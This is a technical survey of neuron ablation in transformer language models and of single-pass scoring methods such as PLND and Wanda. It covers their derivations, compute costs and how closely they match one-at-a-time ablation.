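# Finding important neurons in one pass: parallel detection methods and how well they approximate ablation one neuron at a time

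## Removing one neuron at a time, and what it costs

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text by multiplying vectors of numbers by large matrices of learned weights. A neuron is one row or column of such a matrix, or the number that row or column produces for a given text, called its activation. The most direct way to find out whether a neuron matters is to ablate it, which means replacing its weights or activation with zero, an average or a value from another text, and measuring what changes. *The Hydra Effect* (2023), a study of how language models compensate for such damage, compares ablation to lesion studies in neuroscience and notes that it has a claim to be the gold standard of evidence about the inside of a network.

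Every ablation needs its own forward pass, a full run of the model from input text to prediction. A mid-sized model has hundreds of thousands of neurons, so testing them all takes that many passes. Parallel detection methods instead score all the neurons together, either by algebra on the activations from a single pass or by gradients, which give the rate at which the model's error changes with each activation. Researchers use the scores to locate the neurons behind a language or a skill, and engineers use them to decide which neurons to cut from a model. Both uses assume that the scores agree with the results of ablation, but those results depend on the value that replaces the neuron's activation, the quantity measured, and whether other neurons are removed at the same time.

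### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits a text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and keeps one vector for each. These vectors are the rows of a matrix $X$. Each layer has two blocks, and each block computes a change from $X$ and adds it to $X$. The attention block comes first and moves information between tokens, then the feed-forward block processes each token separately. The running sum is called the residual stream.

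In models such as Llama and Mistral the feed-forward block has a gate:

$$H = \mathrm{SiLU}(XW_{gate}) \odot (XW_{up}), \qquad \mathrm{FFN}(X) = HW_{down}$$

The function SiLU$(z) = z/(1+e^{-z})$ leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and maps large negative ones close to zero, and $\odot$ multiplies two matrices entry by entry. Column $k$ of $H$ holds the activation of neuron $k$ at every token. At each token, the neuron adds row $k$ of $W_{down}$, scaled by its activation, to the residual stream.

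Attention uses a query, a key and a value matrix:

$$Q = XW_Q, \quad K = XW_K, \quad V = XW_V, \qquad A = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^T}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right), \quad \text{output} = AV$$

Here $d_k$ is the number of entries in a query or key vector. Softmax turns each row of scores into positive weights that sum to one, so each token receives a weighted average of the value vectors of the tokens it can attend to. A layer runs several such heads in parallel, and another matrix, $W_O$, maps their outputs back into the residual stream.

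The literature uses "neuron" in two ways. *How do Large Language Models Handle Multilingualism?* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which introduced the parallel method PLND, counts any single row or column of a weight matrix as a neuron, in attention as well as in the feed-forward block, and ablates it by setting its weights to zero. *Interpreting Narrative Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) uses the word only for the hidden units of the feed-forward block and sets their activations to zero. Within that block, the two kinds of ablation are equivalent, because zeroing column $k$ of $W_{up}$, column $k$ of $W_{gate}$ (since SiLU(0) = 0) or row $k$ of $W_{down}$ removes the same term from the output as zeroing the activation of hidden unit $k$. Only the wider definition includes neurons in attention, so "0.1 percent of all neurons" can mean quite different things in two papers.

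### What to put in the neuron's place

Ablating a neuron means replacing its activation with another value, because the next matrix multiplication needs an input from every neuron. The most common replacement is zero. Others are the neuron's mean activation over a set of texts, its activation on a different text, and a constant tuned to do the least harm. *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads* (2024) adds the neuron's most frequent activation, because many neurons have a pronounced peak in their activation distribution.

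The choice can reverse a ranking. Take a layer whose output is the sum of two activations, and two input texts. Neuron A has the value 9.9 on the first text and 10.1 on the second. Neuron B has −1 and 1. The average change in the output is then:

| Replacement | Ablating A | Ablating B |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 10 | 1 |
| Mean over the two texts | 0.1 | 1 |
| Value on the other text | 0.2 | 2 |

A is ten times as important as B under zero ablation but a tenth as important under mean ablation. Both figures are valid because A supplies a constant that the rest of the network may rely on, while B carries most of the information about the input text.

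Real models contain extreme cases of A. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) studied a handful of huge entries in the residual stream of LLaMA2-7B. The largest averages about 2,557 with a standard deviation of 141, while the median entry is about 0.2. Setting four of them to zero raised the model's perplexity (the exponential of its average loss per token, so lower is better) from 5.47 to infinity. Setting them to their means left it at 5.47. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) repeated the test on more models and found that setting the entries to zero is not always so harmful. OPT-6.7B's perplexity stayed at 10.99 either way. These are entries of the residual stream rather than feed-forward neurons, but the same arithmetic applies as in the table.

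For more ordinary units, the two replacements often give similar results. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) ablated the 1 percent of units most closely tied to each grammatical phenomenon it studied, once with zero and once with a mean. The resulting accuracy losses correlated at 0.988 or more in the Llama, Falcon, Phi, DeepSeek and Mistral models, but at only 0.766 in Gemma and 0.541 in GPT-2. The high correlations are weak evidence that the choice of replacement doesn't matter, because the mean activation in those five models is almost exactly zero, which makes the two ablations nearly identical. *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026) similarly finds that filling damaged weights with the overall mean of their matrix hardly differs from zeroing them, because that mean is tiny.

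Setting a neuron to zero also doesn't reliably switch it off. *Language Arithmetics* (2025) tried to silence the neurons tied to particular languages in Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-Nemo, but zero did not have the required effect, and the experiments needed values of −1 and −2.5. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that nothing in a model's training makes zero a neutral state.

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two kinds of harm from replacing a component's value. Deletion removes the information the component carried about the input. Spoofing inserts false information, which makes the model treat the input as a different one or puts the model in a state that never occurred in training. Suppose a classifier relies on one component to tell two equally likely inputs apart. Without that component, it should assign each a probability of 0.5,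 for a loss of 0.69. If the component's value is instead replaced with its value from the other input, the classifier assigns a probability of 1 to the wrong answer, and the loss is infinite.

Only deletion measures importance, so Li and Janson look for the constant that adds the least spoofing:

$$a^* = \arg\min_a \; \mathbb{E}_x\, \mathcal{L}\big(M(x, a),\, M(x)\big)$$

where $M(x,a)$ is the model's prediction with the component held at $a$, and $M(x)$ the undamaged prediction. No replacement chosen independently of the input can do better on average, since a random replacement is a mixture of constants and none of them beats the best one. The price is a separate optimisation, by gradient descent, for every component. On a task of completing sentences with the right name, the loss from optimal ablation in GPT-2 small was 11.1 percent of the loss from zero ablation for the median component,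 and 33 percent of the loss from mean ablation. Most of what zero ablation registered as importance was therefore damage done by the zero. The components were 144 attention heads and 12 feed-forward blocks, all far larger than a neuron, and the proportions may differ at the smaller scale.

### Activation patching

Activation patching is a more targeted experiment that replaces an activation with its value on a text chosen to differ in one respect. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes the procedure. To find where a model handles the landmark in "The Colosseum is in", the experimenter runs it on "The Louvre is in" and saves the activations. The experimenter then runs the model on the Colosseum sentence, overwrites one activation with its saved value, and measures how far the scores for "Rome" and "Paris" move. That activation is restored before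 the next one is tested. Both sentences are in English and ask for a place, so patching components that track only those facts barely changes the scores, whereas zeroing would disrupt those components too.

For a neuron $n$ and a measure of behaviour $\mathcal{L}$, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP\**, write the effect as

$$I(n) = \mathcal{L}\big(M(x_{clean} \mid n \leftarrow n(x_{noise}))\big) - \mathcal{L}\big(M(x_{clean})\big)$$

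and average it over many pairs of texts. Their paper is about attribution patching, which estimates this quantity from gradients.

The formula describes noising, which puts a foreign value into an intact run. Denoising puts a clean value into a corrupted run. Heimersheim and Nanda show that the two can disagree. If a later component needs both A and B to be right, corrupting either one breaks the behaviour, but restoring only one does not bring it back. If the component needs only one of them, restoring either is enough, and corrupting either has no visible effect. Knocking out any single neuron in an otherwise intact model has the same limitation, so it misses neurons that can substitute for each other.

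Heimersheim and Nanda recommend patching over zero and mean ablation in most situations. Li and Janson object that someone has to write suitable pairs of texts by hand for each task, and that a value from a closely matched text can leak information about the original. The choice sometimes matters little. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, knocked out the top 0.1 percent of neurons for each of 46 tasks in six models of 24 to 123 billion parameters, and got similar results with patched values, means and zeros.

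### What to measure

Ablating a neuron changes its layer's output, then the model's final embedding (the last vector before the prediction), then the loss, and finally the accuracy on a task. A study can measure the effect at any point along the way. Zhao and colleagues define a neuron's importance as the length of the difference between its layer's output with and without the neuron, which is a layer-local score. *The Emergence of Abstract Thought in Large Language Models Beyond Any Language* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) defines importance by the change in the final embedding, but its algorithm computes the change in the layer's output as a "proxy" for the overall impact. A change in the final output or the loss is an output effect.

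A method can estimate one of these exactly and still get the next one wrong. A neuron may write a long vector in a direction that later layers ignore or cancel. Two changes to the final embedding may be equally long, even though one favours the right answer and the other the wrong one. The change in loss depends on what the model's predictions are compared with. If they are compared with the true next token, ablation can lower the loss, which makes the neuron look harmful. Li and Janson prefer to compare them with the original model's own predictions, in which case any change counts as damage.

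Accuracy is the coarsest measure of an ablation's effect. Suppose the model chooses between two answers, and the right one's logit (its raw score before softmax) is 3 higher. An ablation that cuts this lead to 1 raises the loss by 0.26 but doesn't change accuracy. If the lead is only 0.1, an ablation that turns it into −0.1 raises the loss by just 0.10 but makes the model's answer wrong. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore advise against using accuracy to rank components, and trust the difference in logits most.

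### One at a time, greedily or in combination

Sequential ablation, also known as exhaustive or leave-one-out ablation, removes one neuron at a time and restores it before removing the next. It takes $n$ measurements for $n$ neurons. Each score measures the effect of removing one neuron while all the others are intact.

Greedy ablation permanently removes the least important neuron, measures all the remaining ones again, and repeats. Removing $m$ of $n$ neurons this way takes $mn - m(m-1)/2$ measurements. Each new score takes account of the neurons already removed, which matters when several neurons can do the same job. The method may still miss the best set, and the damage may not grow steadily as more neurons are removed. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) reports that damage did not grow steadily on 11 to 28 percent of predictions, because a prediction that had flipped could change back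 after more components were removed. A search that assumes steady decline, such as one that repeatedly halves the range, can then stop in the wrong place.

Combinatorial ablation tests sets of neurons together. *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* (2025) searched 21 models for the smallest set whose removal causes collapse, and found that removing three neurons can be enough in a model with billions of parameters. The number of sets grows so fast with the number of candidates that testing every set is possible only for a few candidates. *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (Kendiukhov, 2026) tested all seven combinations of three features (learned directions in activation space, not neurons) in a model of gene activity, but for only eight triplets.

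### The cost for a model of 7 billion parameters

Llama 2 7B has 32 layers with 11,008 feed-forward neurons each, or 352,256 in all. Ablating them one at a time therefore takes about 352,000 forward passes for a single input, plus one for the intact model. If the columns of the query, key and value matrices also count as neurons, there are another 393,216 to ablate.

A forward pass takes roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so an input of 100 tokens needs about 1.4 trillion. The full sweep over feed-forward neurons takes about 5 × 10¹⁷ operations, or 80 minutes on a processor that sustains 10¹⁴ operations per second. One input is rarely enough, though. Chen and colleagues used 1,000 sentences for each language, and with that many the sweep would take about eight weeks per language. Greedily removing just 1 percent of the neurons would take 1.2 billion passes per input,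 and testing every pair would take 62 billion.

Testing a neuron separately at each token position, as activation patching often does, takes even more compute. Kramár and colleagues count 2.7 billion such components for a 1,024-token prompt in the 2022 model Chinchilla 70B. Completed sweeps tend to be much smaller. Kendiukhov's covered 4,065 features in one layer, on 20 cells, and took 17.7 hours.

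Batching lets a processor run 64 copies of an input in parallel, each with a different neuron removed. This finishes sooner than 64 separate runs because it makes better use of the hardware, but it still takes 64 passes' worth of arithmetic. Caching reduces the arithmetic, since ablating a neuron in layer 20 leaves layers 1 to 19 unchanged, but averaged over all layers it only halves the total. Sampling saves more but is not exhaustive. *Structured Neuron Pruning in Deep Neural Networks Using Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) ablates neurons on small random batches of data and uses a bandit algorithm, a rule for dividing trials between options of unknown value, to choose which neuron to test next. Each trial takes two forward passes, one with the neuron and one without, and the researcher fixes the number of trials in advance.

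A parallel method needs one to three passes per input, however many neurons the model has. PLND uses the activations from one forward pass, plus some algebra within each layer. For each pair of texts, attribution patching takes two forward passes and one backward pass, which computes the gradients.

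## Scores computed from one forward pass

Ablating a neuron doesn't change the input to its layer, so the activations from one ordinary forward pass are enough to compute what the layer would have produced without that neuron. PLND does this for each neuron in a layer in parallel.

Zhao and colleagues begin from the sequential test. For a text $c$, the importance of neuron $N$ in layer $i$ is

$$\mathrm{Imp}(N \mid c) = \left\lVert T_i^{\setminus N}(h_i) - T_i(h_i) \right\rVert_2$$

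where $h_i$ is the residual stream entering the layer, $T_i$ is the layer, and $T_i^{\setminus N}$ is the layer with the weights of $N$ at zero. PLND's formula for feed-forward neurons gives exactly this number. Its formulas for attention neurons are approximations, and their quality depends on the matrix and on the version of the method.

### Feed-forward neurons

The output of the feed-forward block is $HW_{down}$. Write $h_k$ for column $k$ of $H$, which holds neuron $k$'s activation at every token, and $w_k$ for row $k$ of $W_{down}$, the vector that the neuron writes. The matrix product is then a sum with one term per neuron:

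$$HW_{down} = \sum_k h_k w_k$$

Ablating neuron $k$ deletes its term and leaves the others as they were. The change in the output is therefore the outer product $h_k w_k$, a matrix whose entry for token $t$ and coordinate $j$ is $h_{tk}w_{kj}$. Chen and colleagues derive the score in this form, as the norm of the outer product. One more step splits it in two:

$$\lVert h_k w_k \rVert^2 = \sum_{t,j} h_{tk}^2\, w_{kj}^2 = \Big(\sum_t h_{tk}^2\Big)\Big(\sum_j w_{kj}^2\Big), \qquad \text{so} \qquad \mathrm{Imp}_k = \lVert h_k \rVert \cdot \lVert w_k \rVert$$

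The score is the neuron's overall activation on the text times the length of the vector it writes per unit of activation.

Suppose a text has two tokens. One neuron has activations 3 and 4, for a norm of 5, and output weights with a norm of 0.1, so it scores 5 × 0.1 = 0.5. Another has activations 0.6 and 0.8, for a norm of 1, and output weights with a norm of 2, so it scores 2. The second neuron is rated four times as important to the layer, although its activation norm is only a fifth as large.

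Activation alone is an arbitrary guide to a neuron's importance. Multiplying column $k$ of $W_{up}$ by 10 and dividing row $k$ of $W_{down}$ by 10 makes the neuron's activation ten times larger, but the model still computes the same function. The product of the column's norm and the row's norm also stays the same.

*Target-Oriented Pretraining Data Selection via Neuron-Activated Graph* (2026) uses a variant of PLND without this property. It measures the change in the output of a single projection matrix, so the score for column $k$ of $W_{up}$ is just the magnitude of the number that column produces, ignoring the gate and the output weights. This may matter little here, because the method uses the scores to find training texts that activate the same neurons as a target task. Scoring a pool of 150 billion tokens with a 1.7-billion-parameter model took only 192 GPU-hours.

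The factored form also saves memory. Zhao and colleagues write the calculation with a diagonal mask matrix, in which each diagonal entry picks out one neuron. An ordinary matrix product with an identity mask would return the block's full output, so a program that follows the formula has to store each neuron's contribution separately. For Llama 2 7B and a text of 100 tokens, this takes 100 × 11,008 × 4,096, or about 4.5 billion, numbers per layer. The factored form needs 11,008 activation norms per layer for each text, plus 11,008 weight norms that are the same for all texts.

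Column $k$ of $W_{gate}$, column $k$ of $W_{up}$ and row $k$ of $W_{down}$ all receive this score, because zeroing any of them removes the same term, $h_k w_k$. A threshold therefore selects all three or none, and counting the selected rows and columns counts one hidden unit as three neurons.

The score is exact for the output of the feed-forward block. In models like Llama it is also exact for the whole layer, since the feed-forward block comes last and its output goes straight into the residual stream. Other designs break the equality:

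- With a gate function that isn't zero at zero, such as the sigmoid, zeroing the gate column leaves part of the activation in place.
- GPT-2 adds a bias to each hidden unit, so a neuron whose input weights are all zero still has the activation that the bias produces.
- Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 normalise the block's output before adding it to the stream, so removing one neuron rescales what all the others contribute.

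### The same identity for a single weight

Pruning researchers had already used this identity at a smaller scale. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models*, introduced Wanda, which scores the weight from input $j$ to output $i$ of a linear layer as

$$S_{ij} = |W_{ij}| \cdot \lVert X_j \rVert_2$$

where $X_j$ holds the value of input $j$ at every token of a calibration set, 128 text sequences in their experiments. Deleting the weight subtracts $W_{ij}X_j$ from output $i$ and leaves every other output alone, so $S_{ij}$ is exactly the length of the change.

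The older practice was to delete the smallest weights. That works if all inputs have a similar scale, but in large language models a few inputs are about 100 times larger than the rest. Suppose a weight of 0.1 multiplies an input with a norm of 100, and a weight of 1 multiplies an input with a norm of 1. Their Wanda scores are 10 and 1. Pruning by size would delete the weight of 0.1, which does ten times as much damage as deleting the other.

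PLND's feed-forward score for a neuron is the square root of the sum of the squared Wanda scores of its output weights. Suppose the more active neuron in the earlier example has output weights 0.06 and 0.08. With an activation norm of 5, their Wanda scores are 0.3 and 0.4, so the neuron's PLND score is $\sqrt{0.3^2 + 0.4^2} = 0.5$.

Sun and colleagues relate Wanda to SparseGPT, an earlier method that adjusts the surviving weights to make up for each deletion. SparseGPT's score is

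$$\frac{W_{ij}^2}{\big[(X^TX + \lambda I)^{-1}\big]_{jj}}$$

where $\lambda$ is a small constant that keeps the inverse stable. Dropping $\lambda$ and the off-diagonal entries of $X^TX$ turns this into the square of Wanda's score. The comparison makes Wanda look like an approximation, but for deleting one weight and leaving the rest untouched it is exact. The off-diagonal entries record how far two inputs overlap. They matter when other weights change to compensate, or when several weights go at once.

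Wanda deletes many weights at once. *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026) writes Wanda's objective as a sum over the deleted weights, each contributing its squared size times the mean square of its input. The true squared change in the layer's output also contains a cross term for each pair of deleted weights that feed the same output, which Wanda's sum leaves out.

A more general score appears in *Symmetric Pruning of Large Language Models* (2025), which penalises changes in two products, $XW$ and $WY$, where $Y$ is a matrix on the other side of the weights. For a single weight the penalty works out as

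$$S_{jk} = |W_{jk}|\sqrt{\lVert X_{:j}\rVert^2 + \lVert Y_{k:}\rVert^2}$$

(this paper puts the input index first). Setting $Y$ to zero gives Wanda back.

Wanda differs from PLND in two ways that affect which weights it removes. First, it compares each weight only with others that feed the same output, and removes the same fraction from every output. Sun and colleagues found this consistently better than comparing across a whole layer in language models, but not in image classifiers. Second, Wanda prunes the layers in order and recomputes the activations after each one, whereas PLND takes all its activations from the intact model. In Wanda, the inputs to layer 20 therefore come from 19 layers that have already been pruned.

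### Value neurons

Chen and colleagues treat attention one head at a time. The head's output is $AV$. Column $n$ of $W_V$ produces column $v_n$ of $V$, and the attention weights in $A$ don't depend on it. Zeroing that column removes $Av_n$ from one column of the head's output and changes nothing else, so the score is

$$\lVert Av_n \rVert_2$$

Zhao and colleagues cover value neurons in one line, by referring back to the feed-forward formula.

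The score should include the attention weights because values can cancel when attention averages them. If $v_n$ alternates between 1 and −1 from token to token, a token that attends equally to the last ten receives zero, even though each value has size 1. A score based on $\lVert v_n\rVert$ alone would not reflect this cancellation.

### Query and key neurons

Query and key neurons act through the softmax, so removing one does more than delete a term from a sum. The term that goes is in the attention scores before softmax:

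$$\frac{QK^T}{\sqrt{d_k}} = \sum_n \Delta_n, \qquad \Delta_n = \frac{q_n k_n^T}{\sqrt{d_k}}$$

Here $q_n$ and $k_n$ are column $n$ of $Q$ and of $K$. Zeroing column $n$ of $W_Q$ removes $\Delta_n$, and so does zeroing column $n$ of $W_K$. The new attention weights are

$$A'_n = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^T}{\sqrt{d_k}} - \Delta_n\right), \qquad (A'_n)_{ij} = \frac{A_{ij}\,e^{-(\Delta_n)_{ij}}}{\sum_m A_{im}\,e^{-(\Delta_n)_{im}}}$$

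The second expression shows that a key neuron affects the attention weights only if its value varies across tokens. If column $k_n$ has the same value at every token, then $(\Delta_n)_{ij}$ is the same for every $j$, the exponentials cancel, and the attention weights don't change. A key neuron can therefore be large at every token and still have no effect, because softmax depends only on differences between scores.

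The two versions of PLND part ways at this point. Zhao and colleagues stop at the attention weights and score the neuron as $\lVert A'_n - A \rVert$. They justify this by a positive correlation between changes in attention and changes in the layer's output. Chen and colleagues go on to multiply by the values:

$$\lVert (A'_n - A)V \rVert_2$$

The extra factor can reverse a ranking. Suppose a token attends to three others with weights 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, and their value vectors are (1, 0), (1, 0) and (−1, 0). Removing neuron P changes the weights to 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2. Removing neuron R changes them to 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3. Removing P changes the weights more but leaves the attention output at (0.6, 0), while removing R reduces it to (0.4, 0).

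| Removed neuron | 2024 score (change in attention weights) | 2025 score (change in the head's output) |
|---|---|---|
| P | 0.42 | 0 |
| R | 0.14 | 0.2 |

P moves more attention, but between two tokens with the same value. When $\Delta_n$ is small, the change in the head's output at a token is approximately minus the attention-weighted covariance between $\Delta_n$ and the value vectors. So a neuron matters to the extent that it shifts attention towards tokens whose values differ from the average. The 2024 score doesn't include the values.

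It also has different units from the feed-forward score. Each token's attention weights sum to one, so the length of their change can't exceed $\sqrt{2}$. For one head and a text of 100 tokens, the whole score can't exceed about 14. Feed-forward scores are lengths in the residual stream and have no such limit.

This matters when a study compares the two blocks. *Understanding and Enhancing Safety Mechanisms of LLMs via Safety-Specific Neuron* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses the shorter formula to look for neurons that help a model refuse harmful requests. It reports that 77 percent of these neurons in Llama 2 7B Chat are in attention. The paper applies one threshold to all neurons. When the units differ, that threshold can be strict for one block and lenient for the other, so the 77 percent may partly reflect the units. One line of the derivation in the appendix also reverses the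 sign of $\Delta$, and code that followed it literally would count the neuron's contribution twice instead of removing it.

Scoring all the query neurons in a layer together takes a tensor of size $\ell \times \ell \times d$, with one slice per neuron, for a text of $\ell$ tokens and $d$ query columns. Llama 2 7B has 4,096 query columns per layer, so the tensor has 41 million entries at 100 tokens and 4.1 billion at 1,000. At two bytes per entry, the longer text needs about 8 gigabytes per layer. Processing the neurons in batches saves memory, but the amount of arithmetic still grows with the square of the text's length. Multiplying every slice by the values takes about as much computation as a quarter of a forward pass at 100 tokens and more than two forward passes at 1,000. This is still far less than ablating the model's 131,072 query neurons one at a time, which would take 131,072 passes.

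### Rotary encoding, shared heads and the output matrix

Both derivations simplify attention to one head, with no positional encoding and no output matrix. The corrections below follow from applying the same definition of ablation to the parts that the papers leave out, and do not come from either paper.

Splitting attention into heads is the easiest to handle. Each column of $W_Q$ belongs to one head and affects only that head's softmax, so the formulas hold within each head. A program has to compute a separate softmax for each head, although the notation of Zhao and colleagues could be read as a single softmax over all 4,096 columns.

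**Rotary position encoding.** Llama, Mistral, Qwen and Gemma models encode position by rotation. They split each query and key vector into pairs of entries, and turn every pair through an angle proportional to the token's position. The score between a query at position $i$ and a key at position $j$ then depends on the angle $\varphi = (j-i)\theta$, where $\theta$ is the pair's turn per token. Let entries $a$ and $b$ form a pair. Zeroing column $a$ of $W_Q$ removes

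$$\frac{q_{ia}\,(k_{ja}\cos\varphi - k_{jb}\sin\varphi)}{\sqrt{d_k}}$$

while zeroing column $a$ of $W_K$ removes

$$\frac{k_{ja}\,(q_{ia}\cos\varphi + q_{ib}\sin\varphi)}{\sqrt{d_k}}$$

PLND uses $q_{ia}k_{ja}$ in both places. Suppose $\varphi$ is 90 degrees, $q_{ia}$ is 1 and the key's pair is (1, 0). Ignoring the division by $\sqrt{d_k}$, PLND removes a score of 1, but the true contribution is 0. If the key's pair is (0, 1) instead, PLND removes 0, but the true contribution is −1. Query and key columns with the same index also no longer share a score.

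The error is small for pairs that turn slowly. In Llama 2, the fastest of the 64 pairs in a head turns by one radian, or 57 degrees, per token. The slowest quarter turn by no more than a tenth of a radian over 100 tokens, so PLND's formula is nearly right for these pairs at that distance. Multiplying matching entries of the queries and keys after rotation is also wrong, because each column of $W_Q$ contributes to two rotated entries. The exact $\Delta$ is a sum of two outer products instead of one, and computing it needs no further forward pass.

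**Shared key and value heads.** In Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, four query heads share each key head and each value head, so each layer has 4,096 query columns but 1,024 key columns. Zeroing a key column alters the attention weights of four heads. An exact score must add the four changes before taking the norm, because they can reinforce or cancel each other.

DAMO-NLP-SG's *multilingual_analysis*, the released code for PLND, handles shared key and value neurons by renumbering them. Before fine-tuning the selected neurons, the user divides each key or value neuron's index by four and rounds down. This gives the right column if the code repeats each column four times in a row. However, the transformers library, which the code modifies, repeats whole heads of 128 columns. In that layout, column 128 of the repeated keys is a copy of column 0, but the division gives 32. Anyone who reuses the code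 should check which layout it produces.

**The output matrix.** The matrix $W_O$ maps the heads' outputs into the residual stream. Chen and colleagues mention that it may follow and would multiply the result, but their scores stop before it. For a value neuron that feeds a single head, the complete score is

$$\lVert Av_n \rVert \cdot \lVert o_n \rVert$$

where $o_n$ is the row of $W_O$ that reads the neuron's entry. This has the same form as the feed-forward score. Leaving out $\lVert o_n \rVert$ is the same mistake as ranking feed-forward neurons by activation alone, because multiplying a column of $W_V$ by 10 and dividing the matching row of $W_O$ by 10 changes the score and not the model.

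With $W_O^{(h)}$ for the rows of $W_O$ that belong to head $h$, the change in the attention block's output is

$$\sum_h \big(A'_h - A_h\big)\,V\,W_O^{(h)}$$

For a query neuron the sum has one term. For a key neuron it runs over all the heads that share the key.

Even this complete formula covers only the attention block. Zhao and colleagues define importance by the residual stream after the whole layer, and the layer's feed-forward block takes the attention output as part of its input. Ablating an attention neuron therefore also changes the feed-forward output. Because the feed-forward block isn't linear, an exact score would need a separate run of the block for each attention neuron. In Llama 2 7B that block holds two thirds of a layer's weights, so these runs would cancel most of the computation saved. PLND's scores for attention neurons, including value neurons, are therefore approximations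 under its own definition of importance.

Some model families add further complications. Qwen models up to version 2.5 add a bias to every query, key and value entry, which remains when the weights are set to zero. Gemma 3 normalises each query and key vector, so removing one entry enlarges the others. Chen and colleagues tested 20 models, including some from both families.

### From the layer's output to the model's output

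Feed-forward scores have none of these problems, but they measure only the change in one layer. The effect of that change on the prediction depends on all the later layers.

Suppose a model reads only the first coordinate of a two-dimensional residual stream. One neuron writes (0, 10) and another writes (1, 0), so their layer-local scores are 10 and 1. Removing the first neuron has no effect on the output, while removing the second lowers it by 1.

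Real transformers normalise the stream before reading it, usually by dividing the vector by the root mean square of its entries. Let the rest of the network contribute (2, 0), so that the full vector is (3, 10). After normalisation, the first coordinate changes as follows:

| Removed | Vector | First coordinate after normalisation | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (3, 10) | 0.41 | |
| Neuron writing (0, 10) | (3, 0) | 1.41 | +1.01 |
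| Neuron writing (1, 0) | (2, 10) | 0.28 | −0.13 |

The neuron that writes nothing in the direction of the read-out now has by far the larger effect, because it was shrinking everything else. This shrinking is usually weaker in a real model. If a neuron writes a vector of length 10 at right angles to a remaining stream of length 100, removing it shortens the stream by only about half a percent. The exceptions are the few entries that dominate the root mean square, such as the massive activations described above.

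The layer-local score does set a limit on the output effect. If the later layers can enlarge any change by at most a factor $L$, then

$$\text{output effect} \le L \cdot \mathrm{Imp}_k$$

A neuron with a score of zero on a text has no effect on the output for that text, but a high score shows only that the neuron could have an effect. The factor $L$ is unknown, can be very large, and differs from layer to layer, so a score of 2 in layer 3 isn't equivalent to a score of 2 in layer 30. The residual stream vector tends to grow longer with depth, and each block normalises its input, so a change of a given length usually affects the next block less in a late layer than in an early one. Gradient methods address this by estimating how much the loss responds to a change in each direction.

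*Target-Oriented Pretraining Data Selection via Neuron-Activated Graph* provides some evidence about the size of the gap, using scores that leave out the output weights. It ranked the feed-forward neurons in each layer of Qwen3-1.7B by score, divided the ranking into 122 groups of 50 positions, and measured the change in loss when the neurons in one group were removed from all layers together. Across the groups, average score and change in loss had a Pearson correlation of 0.71. Removing the top group changed the loss 159 times as much as removing neurons from the middle of the ranking. One such extreme group can account for much of a Pearson correlation, so the result is only weak evidence that the scores rank the other neurons correctly. It is no evidence about individual neurons, whose removal changed the loss too little to distinguish from noise.

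*Target-Oriented Pretraining Data Selection via Neuron-Activated Graph* also reports a case where the score fails to identify important neurons. Removing fewer than 30 neurons with the highest average scores lowered the model's mean accuracy on six benchmarks from 60.6 to 60.3 percent, about the same as removing random neurons (60.5). Removing a similar number whose scores differed most between one benchmark's texts and random texts lowered the mean to 42.8 percent. Some of the neurons with high averages may be very active but write almost nothing, which a score that included output weights would have detected. Others may write long vectors that later layers don't use.

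### The threshold and the every-text rule

A score belongs to one neuron on one text. To get from scores to a set of neurons, Zhao and colleagues use a corpus $\mathcal{C}$ in one language and keep the neurons that reach a threshold $\epsilon$ on every text in it:

$$\{N : \mathrm{Imp}(N \mid c) \ge \epsilon \ \text{ for all } c \in \mathcal{C}\}$$

The rule amounts to judging each neuron by its lowest score. With a threshold of 1.5, a neuron that scores 2, 2 and 2 on three texts passes, while one that scores 10, 10 and 1 fails despite its higher average of 7. The rule favours steady neurons over those that respond to particular words or topics.

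Text length affects the result too. The activation norm is the square root of the sum of squared activations over all tokens, so a neuron with a typical activation of 1 has a norm of 10 on a text of 100 tokens but 3.2 on a text of 10 tokens. With a fixed threshold, the shortest texts in the corpus largely determine which neurons pass. Dividing each score by the square root of the number of tokens would remove this dependence.

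Adding texts can only shrink the set. In their search for safety neurons in Llama 3 8B Instruct, Zhao and colleagues counted how many neurons passed with corpora of different sizes:

| Number of texts | 10 | 50 | 100 | 200 | 400 | 800 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons selected | 8,912 | 4,825 | 3,594 | 2,329 | 2,322 | 2,314 |

They concluded that 200 texts are enough. The count is stable from there on, which is good evidence that the result doesn't depend on a few odd texts. This stability doesn't show that the threshold is right, since with a lower threshold the count could level off just as well at a larger number.

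The dependence on corpus size makes comparisons between languages harder. In the original language study, Zhao and colleagues chose corpora that covered most of each language's vocabulary, which took 180,000 texts for English, 50,000 for French, 30,000 for German and 20,000 each for Chinese, Spanish and Russian. At the same threshold, an English neuron had to pass nine times as many tests as a Chinese one. Chen and colleagues avoided the problem by using 1,000 sentences for every language.

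The released code selects neurons by rank instead of by a fixed threshold. In each layer, DAMO-NLP-SG selects the top 1,000 neurons for attention and the top 2,000 for the feed-forward block. Ranking within a layer removes the effect of text length and avoids comparing attention scores with feed-forward scores or one layer with another. However, the programmer decides in advance how many candidates each block supplies, so the balance between attention and feed-forward neurons depends partly on that choice.

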